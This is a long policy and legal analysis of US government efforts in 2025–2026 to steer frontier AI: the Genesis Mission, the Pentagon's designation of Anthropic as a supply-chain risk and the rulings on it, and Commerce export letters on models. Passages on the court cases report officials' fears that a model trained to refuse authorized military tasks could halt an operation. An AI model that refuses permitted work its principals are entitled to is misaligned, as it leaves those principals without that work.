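The government can also try to build up its own AI capability rather than acquire a say in private companies. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises Congress, made 32 recommendations in its annual report. The first, according to MeriTalk, was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at least as good as humans at every mental task. The Washington Times (2024) notes that the commission modeled its proposal on the secret wartime project to build the first atomic bomb.

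The commission asked Congress to let the executive branch sign broad multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-center companies, and to fund those contracts. It also wanted the defense secretary to give AI supplies a DX rating, the highest priority under the Defense Production Act. Despite the name, the proposal would have paid private developers and given them priority for chips and equipment, rather than taking them over. Critics objected that the commission offered little evidence that China was racing to build AGI. Congress had not acted on the idea when President Trump started a different program a year later.

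### What the order says

Trump signed the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025) on November 24, 2025. It describes a national effort to apply AI to scientific research, "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", but never mentions AGI. The Secretary of Energy runs the mission, and the president's science adviser coordinates the other agencies. The director is Darío Gil, the Energy Department's under secretary for science and a former head of research at IBM.

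The department must build an "American Science and Security Platform" that combines its supercomputers and secure cloud computing with federal scientific data, AI models for particular sciences, and AI agents that can plan and run experiments. Gil's favorite example, which he explained in POWER's *The Genesis Mission*, is fusion energy. Physicists' simulations closely match real fusion experiments, but a single run can take weeks or months. A neural network trained on the results of past runs can predict the outcome of a new reactor design thousands of times faster. An engineer can then test many designs in a day and use the slow simulation only for the best ones.

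The order set these deadlines:

- **January 23, 2026:** list at least 20 scientific and technical challenges for the mission.
- **February 22:** identify the computing available from the government and from companies.
- **March 24:** choose the first data and models, and plan how to add more securely.
- **July 22:** review which laboratories have robots that can carry out AI-directed experiments.
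- **August 21:** try to demonstrate a working platform on at least one challenge.
- **November 24:** send the president the first annual report.

The order mostly directs the secretary to set the terms for outside partners. He must set cybersecurity standards for anyone who uses the mission's data, models or computers, vet those users, and make partners comply with classification and export-control rules. He must also decide who owns and can license inventions, including those from AI-directed experiments, and how to protect trade secrets. Research teams typically keep their inventions and the government gets the right to use them, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. Such rights normally cover what a team invents with federal money, so they would not give the government a claim on a model that a developer had already trained at its own expense.

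The order instructs federal agencies, not companies. It does not require developers to join, share models or supply computing time, and a developer that refused would break no law. The order also provides no money, and most of the work depends on what Congress appropriates.

### What the companies signed and promised

On December 18, 2025, the Department of Energy announced memorandums of understanding with 24 organizations. Such agreements usually record intentions and don't bind either side. The department's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories, along with the chip companies Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Cerebras and Groq. Meta is not on the list. FedScoop reported that OpenAI's vice president for science told officials the company wanted more researchers at the national laboratories to use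 its models.

Partners made specific promises later. In July 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) counted more than $800 million in commitments from them, mostly computing, model access and expertise, with some direct funding. On October 8, eleven companies pledged a combined $2.4 billion. According to MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission*, Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million, OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google $150 million each, with smaller pledges from six other companies. Anthropic took part even though the Pentagon had spent much of the year trying to exclude it from defense work. xAI was not among the eleven.

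The October figure probably includes much of the July one, because Gil's department still counted only $2.5 billion in industry commitments in late November. The October pledges are also worth less than the headline figure. The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms* notes that they are credits and tools, not cash, and that the White House did not explain how it valued them or when the companies would deliver them. A cloud credit costs the provider much less than its list price, especially if the computers would otherwise sit idle.

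Still, OpenAI promised to give the mission as much as the Pentagon could ever pay it under their 2025 agreement. Developers probably hope such gifts will win them paying customers, as with the cheap subscriptions they offered federal agencies. They may also want goodwill from an administration that could hurt them in other ways.

### Budgets, machines and results by late 2026

In July, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments to the Genesis Mission. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Administration Commits Over $5B To Genesis Mission* describes a mixture of research funding, data, supercomputing and AI infrastructure from more than 15 agencies. The total is therefore not all new cash, and some of it was presumably in the agencies' budgets already.

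The competition for research awards was much smaller. It offered $293 million and required large teams to include an industry partner, according to FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*. The Department of Energy received more than 5,000 proposals. It chose 278 projects in July and had 297 by October, when it added twelve larger awards worth $159 million, or about $13 million each. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) presents the twelve as work with "Super Intelligence", the administration's new name for AI. The twelve are useful scientific projects, including a digital copy of a fusion device, a database of RNA structures and software to run particle accelerators, but none is an attempt to build a superintelligent system.

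Both chambers of Congress rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office in fiscal year 2027, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. A Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. For comparison, the department's Office of Science, which funds most of its basic research, received $8.4 billion. Gil told FedScoop that funding was limiting the mission's impact. He has also had to deny reports that he was diverting money from other research, according to Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

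The new machines are only partly a product of the mission. *The Genesis Mission* (Jamison 2026) names two systems at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, Lux and Discovery. The department had announced both in October 2025, a month before the order. Lux was due in early 2026 and Discovery in 2028. The department also announced Solstice, a machine with 100,000 Nvidia chips, for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago.

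By its first anniversary, the mission had unveiled its platform and prepared hundreds of datasets for AI, though Gil said that a huge amount of data work remained and many scientific instruments still needed upgrades. The clearest technical claims are about speed. For example, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York is building a model that Gil says can calculate power flow on the electric grid a hundred times faster. That could save planners a lot of time, but the figure comes from the program's own director, and faster calculation falls far short of the official goal of doubling the productivity of American research within ten years. One year is also too short to judge progress toward that goal.

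### Private data centers on federal land

The Energy Department also has the large sites that developers need, many of them with power lines and water already in place. In April 2025 it named 16 sites where companies might build data centers. By late July 2026 it had announced large projects at three of them, all former or current nuclear-materials complexes.

| Site | Developer | Planned data center | Status |
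|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | SB Energy, part of Japan's SoftBank | 10 gigawatts | announced March 2026, first land leased |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum, an engineering contractor | 1 gigawatt | lease talks |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield, an investment firm | 1.8 gigawatts | developer chosen, completion due in 2031 |

A gigawatt can supply roughly 750,000 homes, so the Portsmouth campus would be very large. The company Pike County Portsmouth DC had leased about 189 acres there by April 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *Environmental Site Assessment (ESA) of Batch 1 Leased Property* (2026). W.Media's *U.S. DoE and DoC partner with SoftBank and AEP* (2026) reports that a trade and investment agreement with Japan set out $33.3 billion of Japanese funding toward the site's gas power.

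The government's published terms are mostly about electricity. Developers must bring new power generation and avoid raising other customers' bills. At Portsmouth, SB Energy agreed to pay for $4.2 billion of transmission lines and to offer spare power to the grid, according to the Department of Energy. At Paducah, the energy company NextEra will build and own gas plants and batteries with more capacity than the campus needs. Private investors are to supply the whole $100 billion.

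The Department of Energy's announcement of the Paducah project, *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026), mentions no government right to use the computers, choose the tenants or inspect what they train. The lease could still contain such terms. As the landlord, the department could ask for security rules or reserved computing time before it signs, when a developer most wants its approval. It would have less bargaining power after Brookfield filled the site with expensive chips, unless the lease let it impose new conditions.

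None of these projects is certain. MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project* stresses that Amentum has won only the right to negotiate, and still needs permits and safety and security reviews. In July, Brookfield was still discussing the use of its data center with possible customers, and Kentucky regulators must approve the power agreement. A lawyer for an environmental group there told the Associated Press that he worried about pollution, costs to ordinary customers and shortcuts in permitting (WTOP News, *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant*, 2026).

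### Is it a Manhattan Project?

McKenzie (2025) reported that, when the mission began, administration officials compared its scale to that of the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program. The comparison fits some parts of the mission, but not those that matter most to control of frontier AI.

The wartime government owned the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, though companies ran them. The Genesis Mission uses some government supercomputers but also relies on company clouds and joint ventures. Under the plan for Lux and Discovery, companies would supply equipment and capital, the Department of Energy would host the machines, and both sides would share the computing time. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that the promised acceleration of scientific discovery depends on access to private companies' large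 AI computers.

**Who employs the researchers.** Many Manhattan Project staff worked for contractors, because the University of California ran Los Alamos for the Army and the chemical company DuPont ran Hanford. Contractors still run nearly all of the national laboratories, so the difference in employment is smaller than people tend to assume. But the Army brought the leading bomb physicists together, decided whom to admit and kept their work secret. The people who train frontier models still work for competing developers, and the Genesis Mission has not changed that.

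**Who holds the weights.** The laboratories can keep the weights of scientific models they train themselves. A developer that gives researchers credits for its ordinary online service keeps the weights of its models. One exception predates the mission. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to run one of its models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, which requires a copy of the weights on a government machine. An agreement to run a model does not normally include permission to retrain it or pass it on.

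The comparison with the Manhattan Project is strongest on **who sets the goals**. Officials choose the challenges, which range from chronic disease to weapons design, and decide which teams get money. But the Manhattan Project had one goal, while Genesis has hundreds of projects proposed by scientists. The mission also gives officials no say in what OpenAI or Google trains next.

**Share of American AI computing.** Genesis involves a small share of American AI computing, whereas the Manhattan Project included almost all American work on the atomic bomb. Solstice would need very roughly 200 megawatts. The private campus at Paducah would need about nine times as much power, and Portsmouth about fifty times as much. Brookfield expects to spend about $70 billion on equipment at Paducah alone, while the mission's federal commitments and industry pledges total about $7.5 billion, much of which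 isn't for computers.

To train a frontier model itself, the government would therefore have to get most of the computing power from private companies. It could pay them for it, as the commission proposed in 2024, or use the allocation power in the Defense Production Act to make them reserve it.

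## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic (February to September 2026)

While the Energy Department was collecting voluntary pledges for the Genesis Mission, the Pentagon was trying to make Anthropic change its terms. The military had been using Claude Gov, a version of the company's model for national security customers, since March 2025. Anthropic's usage policy let the department use the model to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks targets without a human decision. Both sides accept most of the facts of the dispute, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

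### From a contract clause to a government-wide ban

In the fall of 2025, the department wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its AI platform. It told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department and its contractors use the model "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every department contract for AI services.

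Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, exchanged emails and draft contract language from early December to early March. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The emails stayed polite, but by January the press was covering the dispute, and Amodei set out his views in a long essay and a *New York Times* interview.

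On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei in person. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had other vendors that would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that lets agencies exclude a supplier on security grounds. He might instead use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

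Amodei announced on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump used a social media post to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help. Hegseth then posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

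Hegseth did not issue a DPA order. Lawfare concluded at the time that the administration had apparently dropped that threat in favor of the designation and the ban.

### What each side argued

Anthropic said its limits reflected what it knew about the model. Its testing suggested that Claude was not reliable enough to run a weapon without human control, and a mistake could kill soldiers or civilians. Amodei argued that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that the model might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He said Anthropic accepted that the department makes military decisions and had never objected to a particular operation.

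The Pentagon argued that elected officials and military commanders, not a software company, should set the limits on military use of Claude within the law. It said it did not intend to use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. He also said an Anthropic executive, talking to another contractor, had questioned how the military used Claude in an operation.

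Officials worried that Anthropic might do more than ask questions. Eric Hamilton, a government lawyer, told the California court that the company might "manipulate the software" if it disliked what the Pentagon was doing, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026).

The Pentagon is right that it shouldn't need a supplier's approval for military operations, and a commander can't wait for a company to respond. But its fears about Anthropic are less well supported. Before the February orders, Amodei had told the department that Anthropic had no objection to the operation in question. Once Anthropic delivered a Claude model, it could not see the military's prompts, change the model or shut it down. The department and outside cloud companies also tested each new model before the military used it.

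Anthropic could still influence a model through training before delivering it. If it trained Claude to refuse certain tasks, every copy would include those refusals, and tests might not find all of them. The department had more reason to worry about this than about a remote shutdown, but it could have solved the problem by buying from another supplier.

### Could the DPA have forced Anthropic to comply?

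No court tested Hegseth's threat. A rated order under the act might have required Anthropic to drop its contractual limits, retrain the model, or both, and the legal arguments differ for each requirement.

**Dropping the use limits.** The government would argue that its power to make a company accept a defense contract extends to the contract's terms. It would add that Anthropic could clearly supply Claude without the two clauses limiting its use, since it had already delivered the model and deleting a clause takes no engineering. It would also argue that if a supplier could avoid the act by attaching conditions, a steelmaker could accept a rated order and then forbid the army to make shells from the steel.

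Anthropic would reply that the act lets the president compel acceptance "for the purpose of assuring such priority", which means the power covers only whose order is filled first. No other customer was ahead of the Pentagon in line for an unrestricted Claude, and Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons had been in its defense policy from the start. The Commerce Department could withdraw the exception that protects a supplier's regular terms of sale, but it can't give itself a power that the act doesn't contain.

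Anthropic's reading of the text is better, but the steel example is hard to answer. Judges would also be reluctant to let a contract clause keep a working product from the military during a conflict. If the order covered only the existing model and contract, the government might well win. But it would gain less than it wanted, because the model could still refuse some requests.

To defend an order to retrain the model, the government would point out that factories regularly fill rated orders for goods built to military specifications, and would cite the 2020 ventilator order to General Motors. But defense manufacturers usually agree beforehand to make the military version, and GM did not resist its order.

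Anthropic did not sell a version of Claude without these limits, and to make one it would have to train a new model rather than patch the old one. A rated order to do so would therefore direct a research project rather than put one customer ahead of another. The government also could not order Anthropic's researchers themselves to do the work. The company could also argue that its decisions about what Claude will and won't say are protected speech, though courts have not settled how far the First Amendment covers model training.

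Anthropic would probably win a case about retraining. After the Supreme Court's tariff ruling, judges would have reason to doubt that Congress meant a law about production priorities to give the government power to redesign software.

Hegseth's three-day deadline was also far shorter than the time a company normally has to answer a rated order.

The DPA threat is difficult to reconcile with the designation. It makes little sense for the department to exclude Claude if it was essential to national defense, or to force Anthropic to supply more of it if the company might sabotage it. The government could answer that an untrustworthy supplier is especially dangerous when the military depends on it. That is a good reason to find a replacement, but not to order an unwilling company to build software for weapons and intelligence systems.

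Michael's emails add to the inconsistency. On March 4, the day Anthropic received formal notice that it had been designated a security risk, he told Amodei "we are very close here" on their draft contract. The simplest explanation is that officials used both threats to get better terms, and chose the designation when Anthropic refused.

### The two designation laws

Hegseth made separate designations under two laws. Congress wrote the older one, Section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, after a foreign intelligence service used a USB drive to put malware on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Lawfare. The newer one, Section 4713 of Title 41, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. A difference of a few words between their definitions of a supply-chain risk proved very important.

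| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who can use it** | Defense secretary and the secretaries of the military services | Head of any executive agency |
| **What counts as a risk** | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| **What it covers** | Purchases for national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, command or weapons | An agency's purchases of information technology more generally |
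| **Required findings** | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same, after officials report a significant supply-chain risk |
| **Notice to the supplier** | Not required by the statute before exclusion | 30 days to respond, unless an urgent national security interest justifies acting first |
| **Where the supplier can sue** | A federal district court | The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit |

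Both laws also require notice to Congress. Under Section 4713, a supplier has 60 days after being notified to ask for judicial review (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic filed both of its lawsuits on March 9.

Hegseth claimed an urgent national security interest under Section 4713, so he did not give Anthropic a chance to respond first. The department relied on a four-page memo for the Section 3252 designation, which Michael wrote on March 2, three days after Hegseth announced the designation. On March 5, the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems and extended the prohibition to contractors' work for the department.

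Neither law authorizes Hegseth's order that military contractors end all commercial activity with Anthropic. Under these laws, an agency can keep a supplier out of its own systems and tell contractors not to use that supplier in work the agency pays for, but it can't control what contractors buy for the rest of their business. The March ruling in California, reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, gives the example of a defense contractor that uses Claude to run a customer-service chatbot. The contractor could keep the chatbot under a valid designation, but Hegseth's order would make it give up either the chatbot or its military contracts.

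Trump's order was also broader because it applied to agencies with no military role. The National Endowment for the Arts, for instance, could not use Claude to design its website.

### Two courts disagree in the spring

On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's order to contractors and the Section 3252 designation. She found that Anthropic was likely to prove that the government had illegally retaliated against it for its public criticism. Her order did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully switching to another supplier. The government appealed on April 2 but did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

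Lin had no authority over the Section 4713 designation, which only the D.C. Circuit can review. Anthropic asked that court to suspend the designation while the case continued, and on April 8 a three-judge panel refused.

The panel did not decide whether the designation was legal. It said the case raised "novel and difficult questions", including what counts as a supply-chain risk and what makes a national security interest urgent. It favored the government after weighing the harm to each side. In its view, Anthropic faced mainly financial losses, whereas a suspension would have judges managing how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict", according to the order as quoted by MeriTalk. The judges also noted that Amodei had accused the department of "straight up lies", so forcing the department and Anthropic to keep working together would be a serious imposition.

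Those words came from an internal memo that Amodei sent to staff on February 27 and that the press had published by March 4. The panel could reasonably use the memo as evidence that the relationship had broken down by April. The memo can't have been a reason for the designation, because Hegseth signed it on March 3 and nothing suggests he had seen the memo by then.

After April 8, Anthropic could sell to civilian agencies but not to the Pentagon. Defense contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, but they could use it for their other customers.

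### The August judgment for Anthropic

On August 27, Lin made her ruling permanent. To win its free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the government's actions. The government could defend itself by proving it would have taken the same actions anyway.

Lin found direct evidence of the motive in the government's documents. In his post, Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Officials also announced the penalties the day after Amodei's public refusal, before completing the formal findings.

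The government replied that it would have seen the same risk even if Anthropic had refused privately. This was its best argument, because Hegseth made his threat on February 24, two days before Amodei's statement, and tied it to the contract terms. Lin answered that the dispute was already in the press by then. The same limits had also been in force for two years without anyone calling them a security risk. During that time, the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review.

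The breadth of the orders helped Anthropic even more. Fear of sabotage in military systems could justify removing Claude from those systems, but not making civilian agencies stop using it or defense contractors stop buying it for unrelated work. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of the company.

She also ruled that the government had violated due process by giving Anthropic no notice or chance to respond. A week earlier, the D.C. Circuit had held that a supplier has a protected interest when the government damages its reputation and makes it ineligible for contracts. That case involved Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. In Anthropic's case, notice might have changed the decision, because Michael's memo relied on the claim that the company could disable or alter Claude during an operation. By the summer, the government had stopped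 defending that claim.

Finally, Lin held that Anthropic was not a supply-chain risk under Section 3252, because a supplier that openly insists on a contract term isn't an adversary trying to subvert a system. The department also admitted procedural errors, and its records didn't show which less intrusive measures it had considered.

However, Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump's order exceeded his constitutional powers. She also ruled in favor of some agencies that had taken no action or only interim steps. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* expected the government to appeal.

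### The September decision for the Pentagon

The D.C. Circuit heard the Section 4713 case on May 19. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, stressed how unpredictable AI models are, and Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Katsas and Rao upheld the designation on September 25. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, an appointee of President George H. W. Bush, dissented.

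Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). His main conclusion was that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, he did not think the word always implies a bad motive, even though the law lists it alongside sabotage and malicious acts. The majority saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

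The majority then found "ample support" for the department's fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorized and necessary. The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic* reports that Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model could shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. The majority also rejected Anthropic's retaliation claim and treated the lack of advance notice as harmless, reasoning that a response from Anthropic would not have changed the decision.

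Henderson disagreed with the majority's reading of the law. She wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, which appears to reprint an ABC News report.

Her reading is more convincing. Courts often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list by the specific words before it. "Otherwise manipulate" follows sabotage, malicious functions and data extraction, which all suggest a supplier acting against its customer. On the majority's reading, a drone maker that programs its aircraft not to fly near airports has also manipulated the product. The department would still have to find that the restriction threatened national security, but judges rarely question such findings.

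The majority's best textual point is that Congress wrote "any person" in Section 4713, where the older law used "adversary". Congress evidently wanted to cover more suppliers. It may not have wanted to cover more kinds of conduct, but the broader wording makes the majority's interpretation defensible.

The two courts contradict each other less than the headlines suggested. They interpreted different definitions, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with the conclusions in the California case, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Lin focused mainly on whether Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use, while the majority worried about limits trained into it before delivery. The rulings are harder to reconcile on motive, because the courts differed on retaliation when judging decisions that Hegseth made during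 the same few days.

On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing. It argued that the panel had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", as The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports. It also argued that Hegseth had bypassed the notice requirement, that the ruling conflicted with the circuit's own due process decisions, and that the panel had ignored plain evidence of retaliation.

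On November 18, the administration opposed a rehearing, saying the case raised no legal question important enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three cases in eight years is a small sample, and full-court rehearings are rare. But the government's claim is hard to accept, because the ruling could apply to any supplier of software with built-in limits.

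### What the orders did to agencies, contractors and Anthropic

Civilian agencies obeyed Trump's order within days. The General Services Administration removed Anthropic from its AI platform and its government-wide purchasing schedule. The State Department told staff to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP", the Treasury ended its use of Claude, and the agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders. After Lin's March injunction, the General Services Administration restored Anthropic to both the platform and the schedule, according to Harris and Cho.

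In April, Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos, and Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together. News reports said that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, were starting to use Mythos. The government never explained to Lin why it would seek such work from a company it considered a danger to national security.

Contractors were unsure what the orders meant. Trade associations told the California court that their members had terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and did not know what to do about products that Anthropic's software had helped to build. One Anthropic partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about continuing to work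 with it.

Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The company had an interest in a high estimate. The government pointed to Anthropic's rapid growth that spring, but Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had suspended most of the measures by then. Anthropic's estimate depended heavily on Hegseth's order to contractors, which is no longer in force. The surviving designation probably costs the company much less, though nobody has published a reliable figure.

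The dispute also brought Anthropic new customers. On February 28, the day after the orders, Claude was the most popular free iPhone app in the United States. Harris and Cho also cite reports that some users deleted ChatGPT after OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon. Such public sympathy helps a company with a popular consumer product, but it would do little for a small developer that sold mainly to the military.

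### What happens to the next supplier that refuses

If another developer tells the Pentagon that it can't use a model to choose targets for drone strikes, the department can refuse to sign the contract, or end an existing one under its terms, and buy from a competitor. It can also make "any lawful use" a condition of every AI contract. Lin's judgment does not prevent any of this, as long as officials are not punishing the company for its public statements.

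Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the department can also designate the developer a supply-chain risk if the model's limits might interfere with military work, without showing that the developer meant harm. The designation would keep the model out of the department's systems and contractors' work for the department, so the developer couldn't supply the military through a company such as Palantir either. Other agencies could make their own designations under Section 4713 if they could justify the required findings.

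The government can't use either designation law to force the developer's other customers to stop doing business with it. An order like Hegseth's, which covered all commercial activity, would probably fail in any court. A ban across every agency would also be vulnerable in court if officials announced it with an attack on the company's opinions, as Trump did. Future officials may be more careful about what they post, which would make retaliation harder to prove.

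The D.C. Circuit's ruling is a stronger precedent than Lin's judgment. The D.C. Circuit hears every challenge under Section 4713, so its ruling applies to suppliers nationwide unless the full court or the Supreme Court changes it. Lin's judgment protects Anthropic, but it does not bind other judges, and an appeals court could reverse it. A developer would have good arguments against a Section 3252 designation, and officials would therefore have strong reason to use Section 4713 instead.

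No court has let the government compel a developer to remove its limits. Anthropic kept its policy but lost its defense business, so a company with enough private customers can refuse the government's demands, though refusing is expensive.

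## Export controls on models and government review before release (June to November 2026)

The Pentagon's designation kept Claude out of defense work, but Anthropic could still sell it to everyone else. In June 2026 the Commerce Department went further with a letter about foreign users. Within hours, Anthropic had switched off its two most capable models for all customers, including Americans.

### What counts as exporting a model

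The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a license to export civilian technology with military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover software and know-how as well as physical goods.

Taking or sending a controlled item out of the country is an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country. If an Indian engineer on a work visa opened a file of controlled model weights in San Francisco, the developer would have exported them to India. The rule doesn't apply to permanent residents.

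It is less clear what a developer exports when a foreigner only uses its model over the internet. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes between the weights, the model's outputs and access to the running model. The weights fit the law best, because they are the technology itself, but a control on them alone would mainly affect the developer's foreign staff.

A model's outputs might also count as controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and some tools for breaking into computers are controlled items. If a model explained how to build one, sending that answer abroad could be an export. This would justify blocking dangerous answers, but would justify blocking the whole model only if the developer's filters didn't work.

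The government's case is weakest on remote access. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that letting foreigners use software remotely is not an export if they receive no technology or source code. Those opinions are still on the bureau's website, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce power over remote access. The bill suggests that many members of Congress thought the department lacked that power.

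The government's best answer is distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a copy on the replies. Anthropic has complained that Chinese developers do this to Claude. The Harvard Law Review essay on the case argues that engineers can likewise laboriously work out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the deemed-export rule excludes that version. The analogy helps only with foreigners inside the United States, because sending a controlled program abroad is an export in either form.

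Commerce had already put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the export control list in January 2025, when it issued the AI Diffusion Rule in the last days of the Biden administration. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it, saying the rule would have stifled innovation.

### A license requirement by private letter

The Commerce Department can control an export without publishing a rule by privately sending a company an "is informed" letter, which tells the company it now needs a license for certain transactions. The requirement takes effect at once, without public notice or comment.

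"Is informed" letters are fairly common in the chip trade. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that they usually restrict sales to particular customers, mostly in China, and often come before a public rule. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licenses, but these letters don't need their approval.

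Courts offer less protection here than in the Pentagon case. The Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's decisions under it from the main provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, so a company can't ask a judge to set aside a letter as arbitrary or badly reasoned. The company can still claim that the letter violates the Constitution or that Commerce had no power to send it. The second claim is hard to win because the company must show an obvious violation of the statute. The D.C. Circuit said so in *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), when it ruled against a Chinese textile maker that Commerce had put on its export blacklist.

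Willfully violating export controls can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

### The order of June 12

Anthropic released two related models on June 9. Mythos 5 went to a small group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure companies, and Fable 5, which had safeguards against misuse, went to the public. American and British officials had reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank.

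At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a license before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own employees, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

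Lutnick relied on two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows a license requirement where there is an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia will obtain an item. Lutnick cited that risk in the letter, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. But the letter also covered Canadians and Germans, and the second provision does not concern their countries. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using that provision to control exports worldwide.

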